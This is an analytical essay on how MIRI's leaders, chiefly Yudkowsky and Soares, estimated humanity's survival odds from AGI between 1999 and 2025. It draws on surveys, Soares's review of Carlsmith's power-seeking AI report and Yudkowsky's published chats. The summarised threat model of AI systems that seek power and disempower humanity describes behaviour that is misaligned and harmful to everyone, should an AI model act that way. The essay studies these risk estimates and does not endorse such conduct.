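Yudkowsky returned to forecasting in October 2017 with the essay "There's No Fire Alarm for AGI". In his exchange with Caplan, he had mentioned that the physicist Enrico Fermi, two years before overseeing the first self-sustaining chain reaction, thought useful nuclear power was fifty years away. In the essay, he argues from cases like this that no event will convince everybody that AGI is close, so people who wait for such a signal will start too late. This is a reason to work on alignment early, but a reader who thought alignment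 would probably succeed could agree with all of it.

MIRI addressed survival more directly in a strategy statement later that year. It worked backwards from a good long-term future to the steps that would lead there. Humanity would first need a way to end the immediate danger from AGI, and then a stable period in which to think carefully. MIRI thought the most likely way to end the danger was for a responsible group to build a limited, aligned AGI and use it to develop the necessary technology. The group would have to keep its work secret and have trustworthy leaders, a commitment to the common good, a technical lead over its rivals and a thorough understanding of its own system. MIRI wrote that it did not believe any project then met all these conditions, though it could see various ways for one to do so.

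The tone is much more hopeful than in April 2022, when Yudkowsky called survival "unattainable". But MIRI was describing the most plausible route to success, assuming success happens, and someone who gives humanity a 1% chance could write that description as easily as someone who gives it 50%. MIRI also expected alignment to be "highly difficult" and asked whether anyone could use early AGI systems safely at all.

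In the same year Yudkowsky drafted "Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects", a fuller account of the standards such a group would have to meet. MIRI published it only in late May 2022, days before the list of lethalities. The five-year delay in publishing this pessimistic document is weaker evidence of withholding than it may seem. By MIRI's account, staff had wanted to release it for years but never managed a rewrite that satisfied them. Its main bad news, that no existing project was good enough, had been public since 2017. The draft also sets standards for AGI projects and does not estimate humanity's chance of survival.

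### The record compared

| Date | Speaker | Wording or terms | Occasion | What it measures | Bearing on overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | Yudkowsky | "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less" | Extropians list | Humanity's survival, with nanotechnology as the main threat | Direct, but an upper limit from a time when he saw AI as the remedy |
| 2008, reported in 2017 | Yudkowsky | $10 received, $1,000 payable | Bet with a blog reader | Survival after somebody builds a nonaligned superintelligence | Conditional; leaves out the chance of alignment |
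| 2011 | Yudkowsky | "easily larger than 10%" | Discussion of Baez's interview | Extinction from badly done AI | Shows only that he put survival below 90% |
| 2014 | Soares | "only a 5 per cent chance" | *Financial Times* report | Programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI | Close, if people cannot survive without the safeguards |
| 2015 | Muehlhauser | "65%-85% confident" | Reply to Urban's essay | Extinction from superintelligence, in the view of many unnamed people | Implies at most 15–35% survival, but not for any named person |
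| March 2016 | Yudkowsky | "pretty shocked" | Comment on EconLog | Ordinary life lasting two years after a conversational test | Mostly about speed |
| January 2017 | Yudkowsky | $100 received, $200 payable | Bet with Caplan | Nonaligned AI ending the world before 2030 | Very weak; he disclaimed it as a firm opinion |
| Late 2017 | MIRI | No existing project meets all the conditions | Strategy statement | The quality of AGI projects | Pessimistic, but not a probability |

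None of Yudkowsky's statements in the table puts humanity's overall chance of survival near zero. The 2008 bet comes closest, but it is conditional. Humanity could survive AGI either because developers align it or despite their failure to do so. Yudkowsky seems to have considered survival without alignment almost hopeless by 2008, and nothing he wrote afterwards suggests that he became more optimistic about it. In 2022 he added that developers would fail to align AGI. If his estimate of survival fell sharply before then, it was almost certainly because he came to think alignment was less likely to succeed, but he gave no public figure for that likelihood between 2008 and 2022.

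He gives no moderate figure for AI either. In context, the 10% is not an estimate, and the Caplan bet can't be taken at face value. Reading either as a moderate figure would make 2022 look like a dramatic reversal. His later recollection of about 50% may be right, and it contradicts nothing he published, but the public statements don't confirm it.

The silence fits the disclosure account, which predicts vague public statements from someone who is holding back. It fits equally well with a dislike of putting numbers on things nobody can calculate. When Yudkowsky explained his reluctance in 2011 and 2016, he was talking about dates, and he cited ignorance rather than fear of causing panic. He did not say in either exchange that he had a survival estimate he preferred to keep private.

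The evidence about Soares is much clearer. Anyone who had read the *Financial Times* in 2014 would have had little reason to be surprised by his December 2020 statement that MIRI's recent research push had largely failed, or by the pessimism of 2022. For the wider group, Muehlhauser's range suggests a real update. If someone within that range had lowered their estimate of the chance of survival to 1% by 2022, it would have fallen by between 4.1 and 5.7 bits, a substantial change even for people who had already thought extinction more likely than not.

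## Survey answers and published conversations in 2021

There is much more evidence from 2021 than from earlier years. In May, five people at MIRI answered a survey on existential risk. Soares assigned probabilities to a step-by-step argument for catastrophe, and in September Yudkowsky told invited guests that he saw no way out through hard work alone. All of this preceded the Death with Dignity post, and most of it was public by then.

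### Bensinger's survey

The survey grew out of a dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum. Joe Carlsmith, a senior research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had asked for comments on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, which put the risk of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. Bensinger criticised the analysis and quoted his 2017 guess that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would see more than a 10% chance that unsolved technical problems would permanently and drastically reduce the value of the future. Another participant in the thread doubted this and offered to bet on it, so Bensinger decided to ask the researchers.

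Bensinger sent the survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI, and contacts shared it at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). The survey ran from 3 to 26 May 2021, and 44 people (about 38%) answered. He published the results on 1 June.

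Both questions were about the probability of the same outcome, a future whose overall value is "drastically less than it could have been". The cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" in the first question and "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended" in the second. According to a note, the first question was meant to compare the real future with one in which civilisation had made an enormous research effort, such as ten thousand leading researchers working together for 200 years before anyone built AGI. Someone who thinks that even this effort might fail, or that developers might ignore its results, would give a higher answer to the second question.

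Across all respondents, the mean answer to the first question was about 30% and the median was 20%. The answers to the second question were higher and varied a lot between organisations.

| Respondents | Mean, second question | Median, second question |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 40% | 30% |
| MIRI | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| No employer given | 45% | 35% |
| Everyone except MIRI and those who gave no employer | 28% | 26% |

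Bensinger did not give averages for the other organisations. At least four people at FHI gave answers at or very close to 10% on both questions. Nobody named DeepMind as their employer.

Of the 19 researchers who named one of the five organisations, 11 gave more than 10% to the first question, which is 58% rather than the 80% Bensinger had predicted. He thought opinion in the field had partly shifted since 2017, but conceded that the original claim now looked doubtful. He had arrived at it in discussion with one researcher he trusted from outside MIRI, and they may have overestimated how gloomy others in the field were. This is a reason to prefer written answers to later memories of what colleagues thought.

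### The five answers from MIRI

The five MIRI respondents answered the second question with 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The question counts a future in which people survive but lose most of what they might have achieved as a catastrophe, so subtracting these answers from 100% does not give a probability of survival. Bensinger would have included the loss of as little as 10% of the galaxies humanity could reach, while other forum users wanted to reserve the term for losing most of them. The question also leaves out disasters in which an AI does exactly what a malicious or foolish owner wants. It has no time limit, and respondents had to allow for the chance that nobody ever builds AGI.

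These differences matter less for someone who shares MIRI's picture of the danger. Bensinger pointed out that the exact threshold is unimportant to a person who thinks a failed AGI almost always destroys nearly everything of value. But interpretation could still change an answer substantially. One respondent, who gave 98% and 96% to the two questions and may be the MIRI respondent with the same second figure, expected the people in charge not to care what happened. The respondent counted the result as unintended anyway, and said that the second answer would otherwise be more like 85%. The difference between 96% and 85% is about 2 bits in log-odds.

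Subject to that caution, the table below gives the answers in log odds. The last column shows how far each respondent's answer would have had to fall to reach 1%, the figure used earlier for "near 0%".

| Answer | Chance of avoiding the catastrophe | Log odds | Fall to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 34% | −1.0 bits | 5.7 bits |
| 70% (two people) | 30% | −1.2 bits | 5.4 bits |
| 96% | 4% | −4.6 bits | 2.0 bits |
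| 98% | 2% | −5.6 bits | 1.0 bit |

The spread is more informative than the mean of about 80%, because the five MIRI respondents fell into two groups with a wide gap between them, and nobody answered anything near 80%. The most and least pessimistic respondents were 4.7 bits apart, which is about the difference between giving humanity a 50% chance and giving it 4%. Adopting the outlook in the Death with Dignity post would have been a drastic change of mind for three of the five, and a small adjustment or none for the other two.

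We cannot infer from five answers what MIRI as a whole believed. Bensinger sent the survey to 17 people there, and those who replied may have been unusually worried or unusually calm. He compared MIRI's share of the recipients (about 15%) with its share of respondents who named an employer (about 19%), which suggests that MIRI people were not much more likely to reply than others. But 17 respondents named no employer, and some of them may have worked at MIRI too.

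More than ten months before the Death with Dignity post, two people at MIRI put the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 4% or less, so near-certain doom was not a new opinion there in 2022. Three others put the chance at about one in three, so not everyone at MIRI shared that opinion. Five answers are too few to show how common each view was. Bensinger removed the names before publishing the answers, so readers cannot tell from them whether Yudkowsky or Soares took part.

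### Do people understate high figures in public?

The survey's averages surprised a forum user who kept a database of published estimates, because they were roughly the fourth highest of about fifteen even though most of the earlier figures came from people at the same organisations. Before seeing the results, the user had correctly predicted that MIRI's answers would be much higher than everyone else's. People who followed the subject in spring 2021 evidently knew that MIRI was pessimistic, even if they did not know how pessimistic.

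Bensinger suspected that optimists were more likely to publish numbers. His reasons included pessimists' fear of sounding like cranks or setting off a panic. Some pessimists might fear being accused of starting a panic more than the panic itself, and they would speak more freely in an anonymous survey.

Another user recognised the pattern from experience. He had twice caught himself giving lower probabilities than usual for advanced AI within ten years when talking to people who might find high numbers off-putting. In an August 2020 survey he gave his true figure of 65%, but felt uneasy because he expected respected colleagues to say 10%.

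The database's keeper then objected, with good reason, that if people shade their estimates downwards in public, anonymous surveys should produce higher numbers than signed statements, yet three earlier anonymous surveys had all produced lower averages than Bensinger's. One of the organisers of the 2020 survey reported a mean of 23% and a median of 10% from 75 respondents. That survey's question also covered misuse of AI, so its answers should have been higher, if anything.

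Part of the difference came from who answered. Five of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the other. The rest of Bensinger's identified respondents still averaged 28%, so this doesn't explain the whole difference. He noted that the other survey was multiple choice, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal. His own survey may have raised the answers, because respondents knew that he worked at MIRI and thought the risk was high, and some had followed the argument that prompted the survey.

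So the survey doesn't establish that researchers understate the risk in public. But Bensinger, a MIRI employee, did name fear of panic as a reason for pessimists' silence, something missing from the record up to 2020. He did so well before Yudkowsky wrote of "the dictum of not panicking people", when no one was yet asking MIRI to explain a sudden change. He was describing the field in general, however, and did not say that he knew of anyone at MIRI who was withholding a probability estimate.

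### Soares's review of Carlsmith's report

Soares gave figures under his own name. Open Philanthropy had asked outsiders to review Carlsmith's report, and *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Soares, 2021) called 5% "much too low".

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or political strategy, and that make plans using an accurate picture of the world. In its shortest form it has three steps, each conditional on the ones before it:

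1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in harmful ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
3. The harmful ones, once deployed, disempower humanity so thoroughly that it amounts to an existential catastrophe.

Soares gave the steps 85%, 95% and 95%. Their product is his estimate of a catastrophe that happens by this route before 2070:

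0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

Of the remaining 23%, 15 points are the chance that AGI does not arrive by 2070, in which case humanity would still have to face the problem later. Only about 8 points are the chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and humanity survives. If AGI does arrive by then, Soares's figures imply a survival probability of just under 10%, since 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 is 0.0975. Carlsmith asked how the odds would change if AGI came after 2070, and Soares replied that they would be much better, but he didn't give a number. His overall survival probability could therefore be anywhere from 8% to 23% on these figures alone. It would be about 16% if he gave humanity an even chance when AGI arrives after 2070.

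Soares also thought that 77% was "a bit too low". One reason was that some catastrophes would not fit all three steps, for instance if somebody deployed a dangerous system by accident. The other was what he called the multi-stage fallacy, in which people who want to seem reasonably uncertain avoid giving any step a very high probability, so the product falls as steps are added. With about 50% at each step, a three-step argument yields 12.5% and a six-step one about 1.5%. He tested himself on Carlsmith's six-step version of the argument. His quick answers of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100% multiply to 69%, which was lower than his answer to the three-step version, as he had expected. He wrote that his real estimate was higher than either product.

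Carlsmith disputed part of this. He replied that some arguments do need several things to go wrong, and that the skill lies in dividing them where the uncertainties are separate. At a minimum, AGI has to arrive and people then have to fail to control it. But even if Soares was wrong about the fallacy in general, he knew his own opinion, and he said that the product understated it. The 77% is best read as a lower bound, like Yudkowsky's "easily larger than 10%" in 2011, but far higher.

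Soares was this pessimistic because he expected alignment to be hard enough that nobody would manage it after the first sufficiently capable AGI appeared and before somebody deployed one, not because he thought it was uniquely difficult. He also thought institutions would waste any warning, and cited the world's response to the coronavirus. Most of his hope rested on "some other surprise" that he had not yet thought of, according to a summary of his replies published with the review.

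*Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collected ten reviews that December. Soares's figure was the highest, followed by Daniel Kokotajlo's 65%, and none of the other eight reviewers gave more than 9%. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith suggested an alternative way to argue for the risk, by asking how likely it was that "Eliezer and others at MIRI" were right about doom if AGI came by 2070. He took it for granted that they thought doom very likely.

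In 2014 the *Financial Times* reported that Soares gave developers a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards. In his 2021 review, he gave humanity at most about a 10% chance of surviving an AGI built by 2070. The events differ, but the two figures suggest roughly the same degree of pessimism. Whatever hope he gained after 2014 had largely gone by the time he wrote the review, some time between April and November 2021.

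### The September 2021 chat

In early September 2021, Yudkowsky answered questions from invited guests in a chat room. Most guests were anonymous, even to MIRI, but Yudkowsky wrote under his own name and told them at the start that MIRI might publish parts of the conversation. The transcript, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, was public by mid-November.

One guest asked how he would redirect the researchers present if he were their dictator. He replied that he did not know, that the situation looked "incredibly grim", and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. He said people could hope for a "miracle", meaning a development that should not happen according to his understanding of the problem, and prepare to make use of it. He thought this preparation probably looked like "Trying to die with more dignity on the mainline", where the mainline was the course of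 events he actually expected.

Another guest asked him whether the problem was mainly technical or political. He answered that it was technical, because "everybody still dies" even if the social situation were vastly better. He gave the same reason as in the later list of lethalities, that the first group to build AGI would have only three months to two years to align a system able to stop everyone else. When someone proposed stirring up public fear to slow research, he asked what the delay would be for "if we all die at the end", and predicted that governments would respond by building their own AGI first.

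The overlap with the April post is extensive.

| Subject | Chat, September 2021 | Death with Dignity post, April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's prospects | "incredibly grim"; no way out through hard work alone | Survival is "unattainable" |
| What to aim for | Dying "with more dignity" | Dying with "slightly more dignity" |
| Why people should keep working | To be in a position to use a "miracle" | To be able to take advantage if Yudkowsky is wrong about something fundamental |
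| If the leading laboratories hold back | Facebook's researchers, hobbyists or intelligence agencies end the world about two years later | Facebook's researchers end the world perhaps a year later |
| Numerical odds | None | "from 0% to 0%" |
| Place of the phrase | Part of one answer in a long chat | The title, presented as MIRI's new strategy |

Yudkowsky had therefore used the April slogan at least seven months before he made it a title. In both texts he uses it to tell people to keep working because they may be in a better position than he thinks. The chat also records his low opinion of most alignment research, which he still held in April.

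In the chat, Yudkowsky was slightly more open about what might still be worth trying. He said he had "a few stupid ideas" for machine learning experiments, but that they would need trustworthy people working on unpublished projects. He discussed whether Anthropic, DeepMind or the new organisation Redwood Research could host such work, and wished that DeepMind would let its researchers keep discoveries secret without harming their careers. Some of his predictions were also more conditional, describing what would happen "at present rates of progress". He was still not optimistic, since he wanted the closed projects mainly so that somebody could exploit a miracle if one came, but a reader in November 2021 could have concluded that he still had a plan of sorts.

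Before publication, Yudkowsky added a preface that softened one point, after the researcher Andrew Critch reminded him that gloom about cooperation can be self-fulfilling, because people who think it impossible don't attempt it. Yudkowsky wrote that some of the leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world, and that he was gloomy about what would happen once the technology had spread further. The preface shows that in 2021 he was considering how his pessimism affected readers, as the disclosure account supposes. But he responded by adding a qualification and left the bleakest lines in.

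The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, one of the few guests to give their names, accepted most of Yudkowsky's specific points but was much more hopeful, because he thought mathematical proof could keep AI systems within safe limits. Yudkowsky answered that nothing people could prove about the enormous networks of the time had any bearing on "whether the AI kills you".

### The conversations with Ngo, Christiano and Shah

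MIRI also arranged a series of written debates between Yudkowsky and more optimistic researchers. The first began on 5 September with Richard Ngo. Yudkowsky introduced himself as someone who thought alignment "really actually quite extremely difficult", and he mentioned success only in asides such as "in unlikely cases where we survive at all". He was most direct when Ngo asked whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. He said that his theory ruled out very little in principle, then added, "I think we all die because we cannot do certain dangerous things correctly", on the first try and before easier technology spreads. This flat prediction of extinction was public by the end of November, though he did not attach a number to it.

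The exchange with Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, public by 1 December, was about how AI progress unfolds, which doesn't reveal anyone's odds of survival.

The debate with Rohin Shah is more useful. MIRI's *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* includes emails from November 2021 in which Shah asked Yudkowsky to check a summary of his views for the *Alignment Newsletter*. The summary began, "Eliezer is known for being pessimistic about our chances of averting AI catastrophe." Yudkowsky corrected much of the text and objected to the words "main argument" directly after this sentence, but he did not change the description of himself. Shah had also written that people should expect an existential catastrophe unless they found a way to constrain the goals of an AI's plans. Yudkowsky preferred to say that they should expect one "by default", which was a little broader because it did not imply that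 one particular discovery would be enough.

In the conversation itself, on 6 November, he called MIRI "by far the most pessimistic voice" in the debate. He attributed this to MIRI's habit of giving concrete examples, and argued that other people stayed hopeful by describing future systems too vaguely to notice that safety and usefulness conflicted in them. He presented the pessimism as a familiar fact that needed explaining, and did not suggest that it was recent. The log of the conversation came out in late February 2022, about a month before the Death with Dignity post.

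### How much was on record before April 2022

By the end of November 2021, MIRI had already published most of the substance of the April 2022 post. Yudkowsky expected everyone to die, had no plan to prevent it, thought better cooperation would not help much, and thought people should aim for a more dignified death. The post added the jokes about zero, the definition of dignity in log odds, his recollection that survival had once seemed closer to 50%, and his remark that he might as well speak plainly. It also put the message in a prominent title instead of long transcripts, where few people would look for it.

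The evidence from a year earlier is thinner. In May 2021 two people at MIRI gave survey answers close to the April message, and Bensinger published them anonymously within days. Soares's review, which was private for up to seven months, puts the chance of catastrophe at around 90% if AGI arrives by 2070, and higher by his own account. That is close to Yudkowsky's later "probability roughly 1", but below it. The earliest 2021 statement under Yudkowsky's own name is from September.

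It is therefore very unlikely that a fall in Yudkowsky's estimate during the winter before the April post explains what he wrote. If he lost most of his hope late, he did so before September 2021. The 2021 documents do not show whether that happened months or many years earlier, because he was not asked in any of them what he used to think.

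## How MIRI's leaders explain the change

In the "Death with Dignity" post, Yudkowsky described his earlier view of humanity's chances. Bensinger then gave an explanation that both leaders approved, and Yudkowsky said more in interviews from 2023 onwards. In these accounts, the leaders lost hope over several years and also stopped keeping quiet about it.

### The 50% remark

In the April post, Yudkowsky writes that he fought hardest when humanity's chance of survival "seemed more around the 50% range", and that he partly burned himself out doing so. This is the strongest direct evidence of a real update. A fall from 50% to 1% would be an update of 6.6 bits.

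He makes the remark while explaining why he is taking some time off and trying a little less hard. He says he never meant to work at full effort forever, because effort matters most where the logistic success curve is steep. He wasn't trying to prove when he became a pessimist, which makes the 50% figure more believable. But the curve is steepest at 50%, so anybody would choose that number to illustrate the point, and "seemed" and "range" could also fit 40% or 30%. The difference is small in log odds, since 30% is only 1.2 bits below 50%.

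The post gives no date for the 50%, but two later interviews help narrow it down. Big Think quotes Yudkowsky telling the journalist Ezra Klein, in a 2025 podcast, that he realised humanity "probably wasn't going to survive this" on the day OpenAI launched. OpenAI launched in December 2015, and "probably" implies a chance of survival below 50%, so by this account his estimate was 50% in 2015 or earlier. In February 2023, however, he told the hosts of the podcast Bankless that he had kept fighting after 2015 until he had tried everything he felt capable of. If that was when he fought hardest, the chance of survival still seemed near 50% after OpenAI's launch. Both accounts could be true if his estimate fell only slightly below 50% at first.

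The critical essay on deference to Yudkowsky dates the figure of about 50% that he recalls to the years up to the early 2010s. The April post prompted that essay, so this dating may only be an interpretation of the same undated sentence. None of these accounts dates the 50% figure to the year or two before April 2022.

If the fall began at the end of 2015 and had reached 1% by the September 2021 chat, it averaged a little over one bit a year. A steady loss of exactly one bit a year would look like this:

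| End of year | Survival probability |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 50% |
| 2016 | 33% |
| 2017 | 20% |
| 2018 | 11% |
| 2019 | 6% |
| 2020 | 3% |
| 2021 | 1.5% |

Someone whose estimate followed this path could truthfully say in 2022 both that they had once thought survival was as likely as not and that they had been very pessimistic for years. Yudkowsky's actual estimate may have fallen in a few large steps, or started falling earlier.

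Such a long decline might look like poor reasoning. In the April post, Yudkowsky describes himself as a Bayesian who doesn't update in a predictable direction. In other words, if he could foresee being gloomier next year, he should be gloomier already. But somebody who gives humanity a 50% chance should also think there is about a 50% chance that the evidence will eventually make doom look nearly certain. If a consistent reasoner's current estimate is p, the chance that it ever falls as low as q is at most:

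(1 − p) / (1 − q)

This limit is just over 50% for a fall from 50% to 1%, so the fall does not show that the earlier figure was foolish or insincere.

### The rule against causing panic

A later exchange in the post supports the disclosure account. An imagined questioner asks Yudkowsky whether it is unwise to speak plainly if that might drive foolish people to desperation. He replies that he tried for a while to avoid panicking people, that it hadn't particularly worked, and that "There are no plans left to avoid disrupting". He thinks humanity comes slightly closer to surviving if people can discuss the matter openly than if they die "silent and frozen" for fear of who might overhear.

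This is direct testimony that he had been holding something back. He rejects lying to keep people calm, so the rule must have meant leaving things out. He had already been warning the public about the danger of AI for almost two decades, so what he left out was most likely how hopeless he thought the situation was. He does not say what odds he had kept to himself or how long "a while" lasted.

The reason he gives for dropping the rule is itself a loss of hope. Avoiding panic made sense while there was a plan that panic could spoil, but not after the plans ran out, which seems to have happened fairly late. In the December 2020 strategy update that MIRI later quoted, Soares wrote that the organisation was still "searching for plans that we believe may yet have a shot at working". By September 2021, Yudkowsky was telling his guests that he had only "a few stupid ideas".

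A MIRI employee, commenting on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, recalled that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 produced essentially nothing, but still thought it had been the right bet on a speculative idea. A group might make such a bet even if it thought success very unlikely, so the failure need not have changed anyone's estimate much. If Yudkowsky already put humanity's chances of survival at 2%, the failure of the last plan might have lowered his estimate to 1%, an update of about one bit of evidence.

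He made bleak predictions in that chat knowing that MIRI might publish them, so he had stopped following the rule some time before he announced that decision in April 2022.

### The explanation that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed

After the April post, Bensinger wrote a comment listing several possible interpretations of what its title meant for MIRI and saying which were true. He noted that Yudkowsky and Soares had read and endorsed the comment, so it is the closest thing to an official explanation.

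Bensinger agreed that a plurality of MIRI's research leadership, weighted by their influence on its decisions, thought humanity's chances were very low and would continue to run the organisation accordingly. He did not think this "wildly different from a lot of MIRI's past history", and cited Soares's 5% figure from 2014. He denied that everyone on the research team put the chance of success below 5%, citing his survey from the year before, and doubted that the range of opinion had changed much since. He also denied that MIRI would make its researchers think in terms of dignity, that it had given up on reducing the risk, or that it would refuse to become more optimistic if the situation improved.

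Bensinger said he didn't know exactly why Yudkowsky had written the post when he did, but he guessed at three main factors. The first was that Yudkowsky and Soares had "incrementally updated" over the years from "really quite gloomy" to "even gloomier". The second was that they had become less sure which practical steps would most reduce the risk. The third was that, as a result, they had come to think survival was more likely if the wider community talked more candidly and produced more people who thought clearly about the problem. This agrees with Yudkowsky's own explanation that he became more candid because he had run out of plans.

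The comment is good evidence because Bensinger wrote it close to the event and the two people whose opinions it describes approved it. But it is vague about the size of the change. "Really quite gloomy" could describe somebody who gives humanity a 20% chance or a 5% chance, and a fall to 1% is 4.6 bits from the first and 2.4 bits from the second. The comment gives an earlier figure for Soares but none for Yudkowsky. The comment is also hard to reconcile with the 50% remark, because an even chance is very different from almost none. Both can be right only if the years of even odds fall outside the "lot of MIRI's past history" that Bensinger had in mind.

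Bensinger worked in communications, and an organisation with worried supporters benefits from appearing consistent. When he discussed the comment further, the other person objected that Yudkowsky had announced an extreme probability of doom without explaining how his model had changed. Bensinger replied that the recently published chat logs were meant to make MIRI's reasoning clearer, and that the main points of his comment were not new. The logs cover Yudkowsky's reasons for pessimism at length, but not when he became pessimistic. Bensinger did not name any event that had changed Yudkowsky's mind, although he did for Soares.

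### Soares's rise and fall in hope

According to the same comment, Soares gave humanity a double-digit chance of success during at least one period after 2014, following a 2015 conference on AI risk in Puerto Rico and the conversations around it. He was impressed by how cooperative people were, how well they understood the problem, and how capable some of the key figures seemed. He later lowered his estimate because the political situation got worse and, separately, because he decided those figures were less capable than they had seemed.

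This is the clearest description of a change of mind that anyone at MIRI has given, because it includes an occasion, a rough figure and reasons. A double-digit chance is at least 10%, so a later fall to 1% would be an update of at least 3.5 bits. Bensinger reports it second-hand, but Soares approved the text. The account is also more credible because Bensinger volunteered it even though it counts against his argument that MIRI had long been pessimistic.

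The *Financial Times* probably did not badly misrepresent Soares. Bensinger cited the 2014 figure on the assumption that the newspaper had paraphrased Soares accurately, and Soares endorsed what Bensinger wrote without disputing the figure or the caveat. However, Soares may not have remembered his exact words after eight years.

The comment gives no dates for the two disappointments, but Soares's review of Carlsmith's report implies that his hope had largely gone by 2021, at least for an AGI built by 2070. His pessimism in 2022 therefore seems like a substantial update when compared with his views in the months after Puerto Rico, but nothing new when compared with those he held in 2014.

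### Yudkowsky's account in 2023

In the Bankless interview, Yudkowsky described his own disappointment. One of the hosts had heard him on the writer Sam Harris's podcast in 2018 and thought he now sounded more pessimistic than ever. Asked whether he had lost hope, Yudkowsky began with a conference on the risk of an AI disaster, almost certainly the Puerto Rico meeting, which Elon Musk had attended. He had wondered then whether powerful people were finally taking notice.

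He said it led to OpenAI, which he called nearly the worst possible response. Its founders wanted to stop a small elite from controlling AI. He thought the real problem was that nobody knew how to make a powerful system safe. He believed openness would only help more people build dangerous ones. Even if somebody found a safe design, he expected it to depend on strict limits that anyone who copied the system could remove. He remembered concluding in 2015 that humanity would not rise to the occasion.

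He then said two things had changed since. Some of his remaining hopes had run out, and AI had become powerful enough that he "could actually say what I've been thinking for a while" without baffling people. His answer supports both accounts, because the first change is an update and the second let him disclose what he already thought.

However, this reason for keeping quiet differs from the one he gave in April 2022, when he said he had been afraid of causing panic. Here he says he expected people not to understand him or take him seriously. He may well have had both worries, since different listeners could react differently. But people also find new reasons for their past behaviour in hindsight, and he offers no record from the time to support either explanation.

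Yudkowsky's story has the same outline as Soares's: both men took hope from a meeting in 2015 and lost it because of what influential people did afterwards. Bensinger had published Soares's version ten months before Yudkowsky's interview. The similarity is only weak corroboration, because close colleagues who talk about the past tend to settle on a shared version of it. Yudkowsky also dates his realisation to a single day, which is suspiciously neat. MIRI's strategy statement from late 2017 is compatible with low odds of success, but it does not read like the work of an organisation that had lost all hope two years earlier.

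MIRI's retirement policy is weaker evidence of pessimism than it looks, because someone who expected a friendly superintelligence could have the same policy. TIME (2023) reported that MIRI does not add to its employees' contributions to 401(k) retirement accounts, and offered this as proof that the April post was not a joke. MIRI's spokesperson explained that AI would disrupt the future too much for ordinary retirement planning to make sense, "for worse or for better".

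### Estimates after 2022

In February 2023 Yudkowsky still saw no way for things to go well unless he was wrong in some way that made the problem easier. He said he would not keep fighting if he had no hope at all. He suspected any hope lay in a technical solution, and thought people who counted on a political one had not understood how easily somebody could destroy the world with AI.

Within about a year, MIRI was placing its hope in politics. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI reported two changes. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected, and made them more worried that developers could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. But the public and policymakers had responded better than expected to arguments about extinction. Bourgon described a forum at the United States Senate where Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by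 asking participants for their probability of doom.

MIRI concluded that the situation looked "a little less bleak" than it had a year earlier. It still considered its policy work very unlikely to save humanity, but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. Stewart (2024) similarly reported in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* that MIRI had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier AI development. MIRI's estimates therefore kept changing, and not only for the worse, which fits Bensinger's assurance in 2022 that MIRI had not committed itself to pessimism.

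The central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is conditional. *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* quotes the book's prediction that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. The passage continues that "the situation is not hopeless", because people can still prevent its creation. The prediction closely matches the "probability roughly 1" in the list of lethalities, but Yudkowsky and Soares had become more hopeful about what not building a superintelligence could achieve. In June 2022 Yudkowsky had argued that abstaining only gave people more time before somebody else built one.

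The effect on the overall chance of survival can be large. If h is the chance that humanity halts development for good, and s is the chance of surviving a superintelligence if somebody builds one, then, leaving aside other causes of extinction:

survival probability = h + (1 − h) × s

The table keeps s at 1% and varies only h. The values of h are illustrative, since neither man gives one in these accounts.

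| Chance of a lasting halt | Survival probability | Rise in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0 bits |
| 5% | 6% | 2.6 bits |
| 10% | 11% | 3.6 bits |
| 20% | 21% | 4.7 bits |

Two people could therefore agree that a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone and still differ by several bits in their estimates of humanity's prospects. A modest increase in hope about politics could also reverse much of an earlier fall in those estimates without anyone changing their mind about alignment.

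Soares's 2025 figure has a condition of this kind. *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025), a news item based on his remarks to *The Times*, reports that he put the probability of extinction at "at least 95%" if current trends continue. This leaves at most a 5% chance of survival, whereas his 2021 review implied an upper limit of just under 10% if AGI is built by 2070. Since both figures are limits and their conditions differ, they are consistent with an estimate that barely changed in four years.

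The figure for Yudkowsky is more extreme and harder to interpret. *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a profile in *The New York Times*, opens with the reporter recalling that Yudkowsky, when they first met, gave a 99.5% chance that AI would kill him. Taken as an estimate for humanity, this is a survival probability of 0.5%, or −7.6 bits, which lies between the 1% and 0.1% used earlier as readings of the April post. But the reporter does not date the meeting, and a startling remark to a new acquaintance may not have been a careful estimate, so the figure cannot show whether Yudkowsky became more or less pessimistic after 2022.

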